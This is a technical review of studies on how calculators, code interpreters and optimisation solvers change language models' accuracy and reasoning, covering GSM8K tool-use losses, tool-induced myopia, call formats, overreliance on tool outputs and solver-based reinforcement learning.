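Zhang and colleagues took 500 school word problems from GSM8K. In one, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the solver has to find the total, 72. They kept each original and made four more versions of it by adding sentences that sound relevant but don't help solve the problem, such as a remark about someone else who sells clips.

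Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-32B and GPT-4.1-mini, all since superseded, attempted the 2,500 problems under four conditions. In the first, the model reasons in text. In the second, it still has no tool, but the prompt is laid out like a tool-calling prompt. In the third, it can call a calculator, but a dummy program returns nothing useful. In the fourth, the calculator works. The table gives the percentage of correct answers and, in brackets, the change from the row above.

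| Condition | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 85.4 | 91.4 | 90.7 |
| Tool-style prompt, no tool | 84.8 (−0.6) | 78.6 (−12.8) | 86.8 (−4.0) |
| Dummy calculator | 30.6 (−54.2) | 50.9 (−27.6) | 48.8 (−37.9) |
| Working calculator | 52.1 (+21.4) | 75.8 (+24.8) | 76.6 (+27.8) |
| Total change from text | −33.4 | −15.6 | −14.1 |

For Qwen3-4B, the prompt layout lowers the score by 0.6 points, the calling protocol lowers it by 54.2, and the working calculator raises it by 21.4. These changes add up to −33.4 points, the whole gap between the calculator agent and text. They always add up to the gap because the intermediate scores cancel, so the sum doesn't confirm that each part measures what its name suggests.

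The losses were much smaller on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several passages. There the models had search tools as well as a calculator, and the total loss was between 0.6 and 2.5 points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model can often recover from one bad search, while one wrong step in a calculation ruins everything after it.

### Problems that text already solved

To explain why a working calculator did not make up the loss, Zhang and colleagues looked at the problems that each model solved with the real calculator but not with the dummy. Qwen3-4B also solved 603 of its 673 such problems (89.6 per cent) in text, Qwen3-32B solved 94.0 per cent and GPT-4.1-mini solved 95.4 per cent. The researchers call this capability overlap, meaning that the model could already do most of what the tool appears to add.

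The idea is sound, but the figures are weaker evidence than they seem. In text, the models solved 85 to 91 per cent of all the problems, so any random selection of problems would show an overlap nearly as high.

Comparing the working calculator directly with text is more informative. The published counts imply that the calculator agent corrected about 117 of Qwen3-4B's 364 wrong text answers and spoiled about 951 of its 2,136 right ones. In the terms used for the matched comparisons, p is 32 per cent and q is 45 per cent. For Qwen3-32B the rates are 32 and 20 per cent, and for GPT-4.1-mini 24 and 18. A tool with fixed rates raises accuracy only if text-only accuracy is below

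p / (p + q)

which gives 42, 61 and 57 per cent for the three models. Their text scores were far above that. Even an agent that corrected every mistake and spoiled nothing could have added only 9 to 15 points.

### Perfect answers and early stopping

Zhang and colleagues also tried a calculator that always returns the correct final answer. Accuracy rose to 89.2 per cent for Qwen3-4B and 93.4 per cent for Qwen3-32B, slightly above their text scores. They conclude that computation is the main bottleneck, but an ordinary calculator doesn't make arithmetic mistakes either. The perfect calculator also removes the need to work out what to compute, so Qwen3-4B's gain of 37 points over the ordinary calculator mostly reflects wrong or incomplete expressions, which are the equivalent of silent formulation errors.

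GPT-4.1-mini scored 82.2 per cent with the perfect calculator, 8.5 points below its text score, probably because this calculator ignores its input. A model that enters 48 / 2 gets 72 instead of 24, and if it then adds April's 48, it answers 120. GPT-4.1-mini made 2.15 calls per problem and scored 76.4 per cent on the versions with paraphrased facts, compared with 1.27 calls and 84.2 per cent on the originals.

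The researchers also sorted the working-calculator agent's mistakes by type. In 51 to 70 per cent of them, depending on the model, the agent made too few successful calculations to finish the problem. For example, it worked out May's 24 clips and stopped there. In 16 to 24 per cent it relied on irrelevant sentences, and in 9 to 16 per cent it followed a coherent but wrong plan. The models had solved 70 to 79 per cent of these failed problems in text.

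Because so many runs stopped early, Zhang and colleagues built G-STEP, a small classifier that runs when the agent is about to answer. If it predicts that more work would help, it makes the agent recheck the numbers and call the calculator again. They trained it on half the questions and tested it on the other half. Qwen3-4B improved from 50.6 to 69.1 per cent, and to 74.9 per cent when the agent also had to reason in words before the next call. The better version recovered 76 per cent of the gap to text for Qwen3-4B, 23 per cent for Qwen3-32B and 5 per cent for GPT-4.1-mini.

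G-STEP intervenes whenever its classifier estimates at least a 5 per cent chance that continuing is right. The study does not test an agent that always gets a second try, so it is unclear how much of the gain depends on the classifier's predictions.

### The gap without distractors

The gap is larger on the original, unmodified problems, which an appendix identifies as the "Base" column, than on problems with distracting material. This contradicts the paper's presentation of the tool-use tax as a problem that appears when questions contain such material.

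| Lead of text over calculator, in points | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 39.8 | 16.4 | 17.8 |
| Problems with added sentences | 31.8 | 15.5 | 13.2 |

The added sentences lowered text accuracy by 3 to 7 points and changed the calculator agent's accuracy by at most 2.3 points, so they narrowed the gap between the two. Removing them from the agent's input also had little effect, changing its accuracy by −0.6 to +4.0 points. The loss of accuracy from tool calling, whatever its cause, therefore also occurs in ordinary school problems.

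### What the dummy calculator measures

The prompt tells the agent to use the calculator for all arithmetic and not to compute in its head, so an agent that obeys cannot get the answer with a dummy calculator. Much of the 54.2-point "protocol" cost for Qwen3-4B therefore probably comes from preventing the model from doing arithmetic, and much of the 21.4-point "gain" probably comes from a working calculator making arithmetic possible again.

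Comparing the tool-style prompt directly with the working calculator, without the dummy, avoids this problem. The move to the calculator lowers Qwen3-4B's score by 32.8 points, GPT-4.1-mini's by 10.2 and Qwen3-32B's by only 2.8. Most of Qwen3-32B's loss came from the prompt layout, before it had a tool. The dummy doesn't affect the total gap for each model, but the split between calling and computing depends heavily on it.

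The choice of replacement also mattered in *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?* (Khoeurn, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which studied an agent that answers questions by writing database queries. One of its tools translates a structured request into a query, and the agent sees the names of the tables and columns only in that query. Removing the tool lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's score by 6.6 points on one set of databases, a difference that could be due to chance. When the tool was replaced with a lookup that supplies the names but writes no queries, the agent scored 24.9 points higher than with neither tool and 18.3 points higher than with the translator. The 6.6-point effect therefore combined a large gain from seeing the names with a large loss from using the translator.

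A fairer control for the calculator would be to tell the model that the tool is unavailable and let it do the sums itself.

### Room to reason before the call

The text prompt and the calculator prompt also differ in when the model reasons. The text prompt tells the model to reason step by step before answering, while the calculator prompt tells it to answer first and then explain briefly. In the runs that supplied G-STEP's training data, the agent also had to begin with a tool call. The main arithmetic runs probably had the same rule, since every agent condition averaged at least one call per problem.

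Forcing a model to call a tool can greatly lower its accuracy. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, long superseded, on hard competition problems. The model solved 60 per cent in text and 51 per cent when its output had to be valid JSON (a standard data format), a difference that could be due to chance. Elaborate JSON instructions in the prompt lowered the score to 34 per cent, and forcing the model to answer through a function call lowered it to 10 per cent. With the forced function call, the model wrote only the contents of the call, with no reasoning before it.

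*The Format Tax* (2026) found the same kind of loss across most combinations of open-weight model, task and format. Most of the loss came from asking for a format in the prompt, and little from software that forces the output to fit. Letting the model reason freely and format the answer afterwards recovered most of the lost accuracy, and so did extended thinking. Recent closed-weight models lost almost no accuracy. That is a good reason to doubt that a loss of 14 to 33 points applies to current models, which usually reason at length before they call a tool.

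The amount of reasoning a tool saves is also a poor predictor of how much the tool helps. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) gave tools to three open models on mathematics problems. With tools, Qwen3-30B wrote 31 per cent fewer reasoning tokens and scored 4.1 points lower. Qwen3-Coder-30B, a version trained for programming, wrote 43 per cent fewer and scored 10.5 points higher. GPT-OSS-20B wrote almost as many as before and scored 4.0 points higher. One explanation the paper offers is that calling a tool too early can cut off reasoning the model still needs.

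### A tool that the question does not need

A tool can lower accuracy even when the model never calls it. Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Get in the Way*, gave six models 500 questions that they could answer unaided, along with a tool for a related but different task. One question asks for the indefinite integral of x², but the tool computes only definite integrals. Accuracy fell from 98.2 per cent without the tool to 63.5 per cent with it.

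Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite dropped from 99.4 to 23.4 per cent, even though it called the tool in only 7.8 per cent of cases. It could name the instrument that measures wind speed, but when given a weather tool it replied that it could only provide weather information. Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-OSS-20B were almost unaffected.

Paturi and colleagues then added a few lines to the prompt explaining that tools are optional and do not limit what the model may answer. This raised the average to 88.0 per cent, so the models had mostly misinterpreted the tool's presence. But with the added lines, GPT-OSS-20B called the tool on 72 per cent of the questions that needed it, down from 94 per cent.

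All six models are from 2025 or earlier. A similar misreading could explain part of GPT-5.4's loss on olympiad problems, but nobody has tested that.

### How the model writes the call

Most systems have the model write each tool call as a JSON object. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) compared this with calls written as lines of Python, using 14 models and 309 tasks. Eleven models scored at least as well with Python. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 72.2 to 82.8 per cent, but GPT-4o's fell from 81.9 to 55.0. The three models that did worse, including GPT-4o, wrote a backslash and the letter n where a line break belonged, so any script longer than one line crashed. PyraMathBench found similar formatting failures in older models.

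These tasks test only whether the model names the right function with the right inputs, since the functions return their inputs unchanged. They still matter for the solver route, because the ten-line workshop program would crash in the same way even if its formulation were good.

Another test is relevant to planning problems that need a lot of data. Claude Sonnet 5 could issue 70 JSON calls in one response without dropping any. At 72 calls it succeeded three-quarters of the time, and at 100 it never did. It succeeded every time when it used a Python script instead. GPT-5.6 Sol managed 100 calls in either format, so the limit does not apply to every model.

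In *The Remarkable Effectiveness of Providing AI Agents with Natural Language Tools* (Somma, Plante and Premji, 2026), models chose tools by writing "yes" or "no" beside each name. This beat JSON calls by 14.9 points on average, but the difference was only 1.6 points for GPT-5, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did 33.7 points worse with this method. The tasks came from customer service and mental-health support and required no inputs to the tools, so the results are weak evidence about sending a program to a solver.

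The closest evidence from optimisation concerns the language in which the model writes its program. In *DCP-Bench-Open* (2025), a benchmark of constraint problems, GPT-OSS-120B had the highest score with OR-Tools' Python library, 75.0 per cent, but did very badly in MiniZinc. Qwen3-Coder was the best in MiniZinc, with 57.3 per cent, and reached at most 55.5 per cent with OR-Tools. The language a test requires can therefore change which model looks better at using a solver.

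### Longer contexts

Tool descriptions and results also lengthen the text the model has to read. *AgentFlux* (2025) increased the number of tools available to Qwen-2.5-7B, a small older model, from 12 to 30. The descriptions then took up 9,800 tokens, compared with 3,000 to 4,000 for the task itself, and the model's score fell from 16 to 10.4 per cent.

Newer models seem less affected by long lists of function descriptions. When Patel and colleagues raised the number of descriptions to 128, accuracy with JSON calls fell by an average of 2.3 points. This effect is small, since each model was tested on 31 tasks and a single task accounts for 3.2 points.

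Tool results can fill the context faster than descriptions do. When *LOCA-bench* (2026) made the description of an agent's environment 32 times longer, the tool output for Claude Opus 4.5 grew about 138-fold. A program that loads the data from a file, as in *MiniOpt*, avoids most of this output.

*Beyond the Final Answer* (2025) reports that models taking more turns with their tools tend to score lower. But weak models may need more attempts, so this does not show that the extra turns cause the lower scores.

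### When running the code supplies the gain

School arithmetic is easy to do in text, but *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) uses a task that is very hard to do that way. A hidden rule consists of many terms, each of which checks whether three particular bits are all 1. An example's label depends on whether an odd number of its active terms pass the check. The model gets the first terms of the rule and 32 labelled examples, and has to find the next term from 220 possibilities. To do that, it must work out the known terms for each example and cancel their effect on the label. With 255 known terms, about half of them active in each example, this takes about 4,080 small checks if the model uses all the examples.

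With 15 known terms and no tools, GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 10 of 10 attempts and Claude Opus 4.8 in 6 of 10. With 255 terms and no tools, GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 1 of 100 attempts and Claude Opus 4.8 in 0 of 100. When they could run code, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 44 of 50 attempts with 255 terms and Claude Opus 4.8 in 49 of 50. Four of GPT-5.6 Sol's six failures were server errors. Both models have since been superseded.

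Koplow and colleagues then separated writing the code from running it. Two smaller Qwen3 models first solved a step with code. The researchers left the working program and its output in the conversation, switched off execution and gave the models the next step, with three chances to revise. Neither model scored above 0.4 per cent, about what guessing would give, so having the right program did not help them when they had to carry it out themselves.

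Nobody seems to have run a chain of conditions like this on optimisation problems. The nearest measure of the loss from calling a tool comes from Guo and colleagues, who found that models failed 6 to 24 per cent of longer swapping puzzles even with an exact solver. A loss of that size could easily cancel the gain on GSM8K, but not on the hardest network-flow problems in OPT-Engine, because DeepSeek-V3.2 solved none of those in text and a tool could not lower its score.

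## Studies of the reasoning written alongside tool calls

A tool can change the argument a model writes around its answer, as well as how often the answer is right. A score for the final value misses changes in the argument, because a right value can follow a bad argument. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) sorts right answers with bad arguments into four types. In the first, a mistake doesn't affect the final answer, as when a model finds x = −5 instead of 5 but only |x| is needed. In the second, the model makes an unproven assumption that happens to hold. In the third, an unsound method gives the right number by coincidence. In the fourth, which the paper calls a miracle step, the right expression appears after steps that don't lead to it.

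How much the written steps matter depends on what the answer is for. A workshop owner who wants this month's plan needs only "20 tables and 20 chairs", but a student asked for a proof or an auditor who has to approve the plan needs the steps. The steps also matter when a conclusion goes beyond the cases checked. Suppose the owner asks how the plan depends on what a table earns. Each extra table takes up the cutting time of two chairs, which together earn 60, so the plan changes once a table earns more than 60. A model that solves the problem only for earnings of 40, 45, 50 and 55 gets the same plan each time and may wrongly report that the plan does not depend on them.

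### Problems for which code helps but does not suffice

*From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, November 2025) tests whether access to a code interpreter makes a model's argument worse. It uses the term tool-induced myopia for a failure in which a model narrows its reasoning to what the tool can compute. The code runs correctly and the answer may be right, but the model lists cases instead of proving a claim, skips steps, or treats a numerical check as a general guarantee. Using code for an exact calculation does not count as myopia if the model also gives the derivation.

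The researchers built their test set, PYMATH, by having GPT-5 sort 3,472 competition problems and keeping the 1,679 for which it judged Python useful but not sufficient. Two of them checked a sample of 40, and both agreed with 76 per cent of the labels that put a problem in this group, so up to a quarter of the set may not belong. They tested seven models, all since superseded, on 1,000 of the problems, with and without the provider's own interpreter, and kept the rest for training.

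They used four measures:

- Final-answer accuracy is the share of problems with the right answer.
- Win rate comes from a side-by-side comparison. GPT-5 reads the same model's two solutions in random order and scores each from 0 to 5 for errors of logic, assumption, creativity (a wrong or unoriginal strategy) and arithmetic. The solution with the lower average wins.
- Miss rate is the number of steps in a reference solution that the model's solution lacks, divided by the number of steps in the reference. GPT-5 does the counting.
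- Step accuracy comes from a process reward model, a small model trained on about 800,000 labelled steps to judge whether each step is correct.

The last three measures cover only problems that the model answered correctly. Each cell of the table gives two percentages, the first for text only and the second for the interpreter.

| Model | Accuracy | Win rate | Miss rate | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
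| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0 / 28.7 | 58.6 / 41.4 | 45.7 / 49.9 | 93.0 / 88.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6 / 27.0 | 54.4 / 45.6 | 48.1 / 49.9 | 88.6 / 85.9 |
| o4-mini | 45.1 / 64.4 | 49.0 / 50.9 | 45.5 / 47.6 | 73.6 / 67.9 |
| GPT-5 | 67.5 / 71.9 | 56.0 / 44.0 | 38.8 / 43.8 | 57.5 / 50.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3 / 25.1 | 52.7 / 47.3 | 54.2 / 56.6 | 65.0 / 68.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4 / 45.7 | 54.6 / 45.4 | 40.2 / 40.9 | 81.5 / 78.8 |
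| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0 / 40.5 | 41.3 / 58.6 | 50.9 / 52.8 | 77.9 / 57.8 |
| Average | 37.8 / 43.3 | 52.4 / 47.6 | 46.2 / 48.8 | 76.7 / 71.1 |

On average, the interpreter raised accuracy by 5.5 points and made all three reasoning scores worse. Most of the gain came from o4-mini and Claude Opus 4. The other five models gained an average of 1.3 points.

With the interpreter, the models made fewer arithmetic errors, but errors of logic, assumption and creativity rose in nearly every case. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues also grouped the solutions by number of tool calls, from 0–3 up to 12 or more. For most models, all three reasoning scores worsened as the number of calls rose.

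### A search in place of a derivation

One of their problems is to find every set of six consecutive positive integers that can be split into three pairs so that two of the products add up to the third. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved a few of the possible equations by hand and found the set 6 to 11. It then wrote a script that tried all 15 pairings for each starting number up to some bound, which found two more sets, 1 to 6 and 2 to 7. The model wrote that the search "strongly suggests" there are no others.

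All three sets are right, but nothing in the solution rules out a fourth beyond the bound. A short argument does. If n is the smallest number, no product can exceed

(n + 4)(n + 5) = n² + 9n + 20

and the other two products must add up to at least

n(n + 3) + (n + 1)(n + 2) = 2n² + 6n + 2

The two sides can be equal only if 2n² + 6n + 2 ≤ n² + 9n + 20, which simplifies to (n − 6)(n + 3) ≤ 0, so n is at most 6. With this bound, the script needs to check only six starting numbers, or 90 pairings, and its output completes a proof. The model's search was a reasonable step, but it was inconclusive without this two-line argument.

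In another example, a chess piece starts in a corner of a 7 × 7 board and may move to any neighbouring cell except those in its own column. The task is to find the most cells it can visit without repeating one. o4-mini correctly answered 43 but did not give the "sharper" counting argument it mentioned for the upper limit. The argument is that every move changes the column by one, so the piece alternates between odd and even columns. The even columns have 21 cells, so a path that starts in an odd column can visit at most 22 cells in odd columns and 43 in all.

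A solver avoids this gap because its certificate covers every feasible plan. When a model uses a solver for a planning problem, the reasoning that still needs checking is how it turned the question into a formulation.

### How strong the evidence is

The examples show that tool-induced myopia happens, but the scores are weaker evidence of how common it is. If GPT-5 compared only pairs in which both solutions were right, there were at most 243 comparisons for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and chance would typically move its win rate by about 3 points. Its 52.7 per cent for text therefore cannot be distinguished from a tie, and neither can the two figures for o4-mini. Only three of the seven results are clearly more than chance. In those, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5 reasoned better in text, and Claude Opus 4 reasoned better with the interpreter.

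Claude Opus 4 and o4-mini gained the most accuracy with the tool and were the only models to win more comparisons with it. This does not fit the idea that the tool improves accuracy at the expense of reasoning. However, their miss rates rose slightly, and Claude's step accuracy fell by 20 points.

The judges are also models. The four error types come from *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), which also had a model grade olympiad proofs using a marking scheme and a correct solution, and reported that the model failed at this. Model graders have improved since then, but they still fall short of people. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 48 solutions with planted errors, and none agreed with the human marks as closely as two experts agreed with each other.

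*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared seven model judges with more than 1,000 hours of expert marking of university-level proofs and found several judges too generous. Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2 per cent of the proofs, while the experts passed 67.7 per cent. Equal generosity to both solutions would not affect a side-by-side comparison, but a preference for a certain style would. A solution written without tools reads like a textbook, while one written with an interpreter may mix code, output and short comments. A judge that rewards polished prose would prefer the first even if the logic were equally good. The wording of the win-rate prompt may add to this bias, since a judge that follows it will mark down brute force as unoriginal even when the search is complete. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026)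 found that the accuracy of every model it tested as a proof checker depended on the prompt.

The miss rate is more reliable in one respect, because the judge is given a reference solution. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that, with a reference, cheap judges do as well as the strongest ones at passing or failing a proof. But the miss rate also penalises valid solutions that use a different method from the reference. Even without tools, the models' correct solutions lacked 46 per cent of the reference steps. Adding the interpreter raised this by 2.6 percentage points, about a quarter of a step in a ten-step solution.

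Step accuracy is the least reliable of the three measures. GPT-5, the most accurate solver, has the lowest step accuracy, and GPT-4.1-mini has the highest. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues acknowledge that step scorers do badly on long reasoning, which solutions with many tool calls tend to contain.

Problem difficulty could also explain the trend with the number of calls, since harder problems probably need more calls and are also harder to argue well. The researchers found that the miss rate did not depend on how long or complex the code was, but this does not rule out an effect of difficulty. Comparing solutions within each difficulty level could test for one, and the data exist for the roughly 86 per cent of problems that come from Omni-MATH, which rates difficulty.

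Two of the researchers also read 70 correct solutions themselves and found myopia in 54.3 per cent. These were the ten from each model that looked worst, based on GPT-5's preference for the text version, errors flagged by the step scorer, and a high miss rate. The share among all correct solutions is therefore probably much lower.

### A one-sentence prompt and preference training

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues tried two remedies on GPT-4.1. The first adds one sentence after the problem, telling the model to treat code and its results only as hints and to derive the solution by mathematical reasoning.

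The second is preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers, one labelled as better. GPT-4.1 with the added sentence wrote the better answer in each pair. GPT-4.1 then made the worse answer by rewriting passages of the same solution to rely on the code output, with phrases such as "the computation suggests". Both answers kept the same results, so the training could not reward accuracy directly. The table gives the win rate against GPT-4.1 with the ordinary interpreter.

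| GPT-4.1 | Accuracy | Win rate | Miss rate | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 24.6% | 54.4% | 48.1% | 88.6% |
| Interpreter | 27.0% | – | 49.9% | 85.9% |
| Interpreter and added sentence | 25.1% | 52.7% | 49.4% | 82.9% |
| Interpreter and preference training | 27.6% | 58.2% | 46.6% | 83.3% |

Adding the sentence loses most of the accuracy gained from the interpreter, and its benefit is small. The win rate against the ordinary interpreter is 52.7 per cent, only 2.7 points above the 50 per cent expected from an unchanged model, and the difference could be chance. The paper describes this as a rise from 45.6 per cent, but that figure was measured against text.

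Preference training did better, raising the win rate to 58.2 per cent and lowering the miss rate by 3.3 points. Accuracy rose by 0.6 points, or six problems in 1,000. The worse answers shared a few stock phrases, so the model might have learned to avoid those phrases instead of reasoning better. The lower miss rate counts against this, because different wording alone would not supply missing steps. Step accuracy still fell slightly under both remedies, and nobody seems to have tried either on a stronger model.

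### Calls that add cost without adding information

A model can also call a tool when it needs no more information. In *Beyond Accuracy* (April 2026), Su, Huang and colleagues looked for wasteful patterns in the runs of 13 open models on mathematics and research questions. They described four and measured each in the setting where it was most prominent.

| Pattern | Model and test | Share of runs | Cost compared with other runs |
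|---|---|---|---|
| Calls that only confirm | Qwen3-235B-Instruct, MATH | 81% | 1.77 times |
| Mixing of tools | DeepSeek-V3.1, research questions | 59% | 2.42 times |
| Unfamiliar tool | Qwen2.5-72B, AIME 2024 | 33% | 2.15 times |
| Broken call format | Tongyi-DeepResearch, factual questions | 100% | – |

In a typical confirming call, Qwen3-235B-Thinking worked out that a lottery player who wins a prize has a 1 in 115 chance of holding the grand prize, then ran Python and got the same answer. Amonkar and colleagues saw similar duplication when models translated puzzles for a solver. Tool mixing, which means alternating between web search and Python within one question, made DeepSeek-V3.1's runs longer with no obvious gain in accuracy.

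The third pattern concerns models that had probably seen little Python tool use in training. Qwen2.5-7B, asked for the largest real part of a complex expression, wrote a program without a print statement, so the tool returned nothing. Printing the value would not have corrected the answer, because the model had already made a sign error by hand that gave 504 instead of 432. The model answered 108√31, or about 601, but the correct answer is 540.

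Su and colleagues measure cost in units of reading one token. Each call interrupts the model, and they assume that the server then has to read the whole conversation again. Writing also becomes slower as the conversation grows. Their formula adds up, over all turns,

context + γ × context × tokens written

where the context is the length of the conversation at the start of the turn and γ depends on the model and the hardware. This cost tracked actual running time closely (a correlation of 0.93).

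However, the formula overstates the relative compute used by late confirming calls. Suppose Qwen3-32B, for which γ = 0.002, reads a 500-token question, writes a 9,500-token solution, calls a tool that returns 50 tokens, and finishes with 450 more tokens. The formula gives 10,000 for the first turn and about 19,100 for the second, but it ignores the growth of the context while the model writes the solution. Counting that growth raises the first turn to about 100,000, and the confirming call then adds only 19 per cent.

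Whether a confirming call is wasteful also depends on how often such calls catch mistakes, which the study does not measure. Its detection rule counts every call made after the model has stated an answer, including calls that lead to a correction. The models may also have made these calls because they were instructed to. The only system prompt printed in the paper, used for the research questions, requires them to verify all calculations with Python before answering. *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues, 2026) found that the models that reason best with an interpreter check and revise their work more often than weaker ones.

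Su and colleagues also found that runs with wrong answers cost more than runs with right ones, and, unlike Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, they controlled for difficulty. The gap persisted after this control, but the correlation between cost and correctness was only −0.04. Cost therefore explains less than 0.2 per cent of the variation in correctness and is a very weak predictor of whether a particular answer is right. Su and colleagues do not claim that extra calls cause errors.

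### When the reasoning and the tool disagree

Written reasoning can also contain the right answer while the final answer is wrong. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 300 single calculations and a code executor whose output had been secretly altered. The altered number was between half and twice the size of the true one, and in half of the problems it also had the wrong sign. The models reported the false value 35.5 per cent of the time, and 33.5 per cent of the time on problems they had solved without a tool. Across all problems, the rate ranged from 4.9 per cent for Muse Glimmer-30B to 60.4 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano.

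The full reasoning was available for two Qwen3 models. In the runs where they gave the false value, their reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88 and 96 per cent of cases, respectively, and contained the correct value in 73 and 64 per cent. An auditor who read the reasoning could have found the right answer in most of these runs, but a user who saw only the final answer could not.

Six models adopted 40.2 per cent of false values when these came from the executor, but only 1.8 per cent when the user supplied the same output in a message. Instructing the models to check conflicting results with further calls lowered the rate for executor values to 30.4 per cent and did not reduce accuracy when the tool worked.

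A working interpreter does not alter numbers in this way, but a formulation error that raises no exception also produces a wrong number that looks authoritative. A call that checks the plan against the question can expose some of these errors, such as the workshop's missing cutting limit, and is worth making.

Some models ignore correct tool results. *When to Trust Tools?* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studied open models of 4 to 32 billion parameters trained to use Python on competition problems. In one example, the model had to find the square of the shortest distance from the origin to the curve y = x²/2 − 9. The tool returned the correct answer, 17, but the model kept its own answer of 18. In every combination of model and test examined, at least 15 per cent of the errors came from ignoring a correct result.

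Xu and colleagues reduced these errors without retraining. Their system averages the probabilities that the model assigned to the tokens of its own code, then tells the model to accept the result if the average is high and to think again if it is low. Accuracy rose by 4.1 to 7.5 points, depending on the model. However, a model can be confident in code that uses the wrong formulation, and telling it to trust the result would then make the error harder to catch.

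## Training and routing experiments on when to call a tool

Many of the accuracy losses that come with tools seem to result from bad habits, such as stopping after one calculation, writing programs that crash, or rejecting a correct result. G-STEP, which makes an agent recheck its work, recovered part of the lost accuracy, and preference training improved the arguments that GPT-4.1 wrote around its code. Reinforcement learning may change these habits more deeply, because the model uses the tool during training and gets a score for every attempt.

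### How a solver's output becomes a reward

The clearest example for optimisation is *Solver-Informed RL*, a 2025 study led by researchers at the Chinese company Cardinal Operations. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model since superseded, to write Gurobi programs. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The model reads a problem and writes an analysis, a formulation and a program, each between its own tags. It does this several times for each problem.
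2. A test program runs the code. It records the solver's answer or the error, and saves the formulation as an LP file, a standard text format that lists the variables and constraints as the solver received them.
3. A set of fixed rules turns the outcome into a reward.
4. The training algorithm makes the model more likely to write the responses that scored above average and less likely to write the others, with a cap on the size of each change.

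The reward is a sum:

reward = format + execution + accuracy

The model earns separate rewards for using the right layout, writing code that runs and getting the correct value. A second stage of training adds a bonus if the value is right and the LP file shows an advanced technique, such as a constraint that a binary variable switches on and off.

In the workshop problem, a program without the cutting limit returns 1450, so it earns the first two parts but not the third. A program without the table limit returns 1400 and earns all three. The reward therefore misses the same errors as a benchmark that checks only the value, and training can reinforce them.

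The training answers are also uncertain, because a language model wrote the problems and then solved them. To choose an answer, the researchers had the model solve each problem in ten different roles and scored each program by

S = √n₁ + √n₂ + √n₃ + √n₄

where the four numbers count how many of the ten programs agree with it on the value, on whether to maximise or minimise, on the number of yes-or-no variables and on the number of other whole-number variables. Take the workshop variant with three cutting hours per table and 75 in all, where whole tables give 1370 and fractional ones 1375. Suppose four programs allow fractions and return 1375, three require whole numbers and return 1370, and three require whole numbers but return three other wrong values. A vote on values alone picks 1375. The score gives 10.3 to the programs that return 1375 and 10.5 to those that return 1370, because six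 programs agree on whole numbers. With five attempts by the untrained 7B model, this method raised average accuracy on five benchmarks to 45.0 per cent, against 42.2 for a vote on values and 37.6 for a single attempt. It does not help when most attempts share the same misreading.

### What the training fixed

The table shows the percentage of problems solved in one attempt. DeepSeek-V3, which has also been superseded, has 671 billion parameters, nearly a hundred times as many as the trained model.

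| Benchmark | 7B model before training | After training | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NL4Opt | 65.7 | 96.3 | 95.9 |
| MAMO Easy | 81.9 | 90.0 | 88.3 |
| MAMO Complex | 17.1 | 62.1 | 51.1 |
| IndustryOR | 19.0 | 33.0 | 37.0 |
| OptMATH | 4.1 | 29.0 | 32.6 |

The comparison with DeepSeek-V3 is rough because the researchers corrected some of the test questions before scoring their own model, but took DeepSeek's scores from other papers. The gains over the untrained model are too large for the corrections to matter.

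After training, most programs ran, and most of the remaining errors were wrong answers from programs that ran. On MAMO Complex, 97.2 per cent of the programs ran and returned a valid result, but only 62.1 per cent were right, so programs that ran produced about 93 per cent of the wrong answers. The share was 94 per cent on IndustryOR and 83 per cent on OptMATH. Training of this kind can prevent most of the errors caused by faulty code, but the Qwen3-4B model trained for OPT-Engine still failed to produce working programs for most travelling salesman and inventory problems.

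Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for drifting far from the earlier version of the model. The researchers applied it to the formulation and the program but not to the analysis, so that the model could try new ways of reasoning about a problem while retaining its knowledge of Gurobi's commands. When they removed the penalty entirely, the share of OptMATH programs that ran fell from 88.1 to 72.5 per cent.

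*OptiMind* found similar gains with GPT-OSS-20B, a larger open model. Training added 5.7 points on IndustryOR, 20.3 on MAMO Complex and 9.0 on OptMATH. Adding expert-written hints to the prompt also helped most of the models tested, by up to 5.6, 12.1 and 12.8 points on the same three sets. Hints can therefore provide some of the benefit of training, and they are much cheaper to produce.

### Reasoning at length before formulating

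In *DeepOR* (AAAI 2026), Xiao, Wang and colleagues trained a model to think for longer before it writes a formulation. They had OpenAI's o3 solve 30 problems, then merged the steps of its correct solutions into a flowchart. The flowchart has 21 thinking steps, such as interpreting the terms in the question, and 13 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether the formulation contains quadratic constraints. A language model followed the flowchart to write worked solutions to 10,000 problems, and they trained Qwen3-8B on these solutions.

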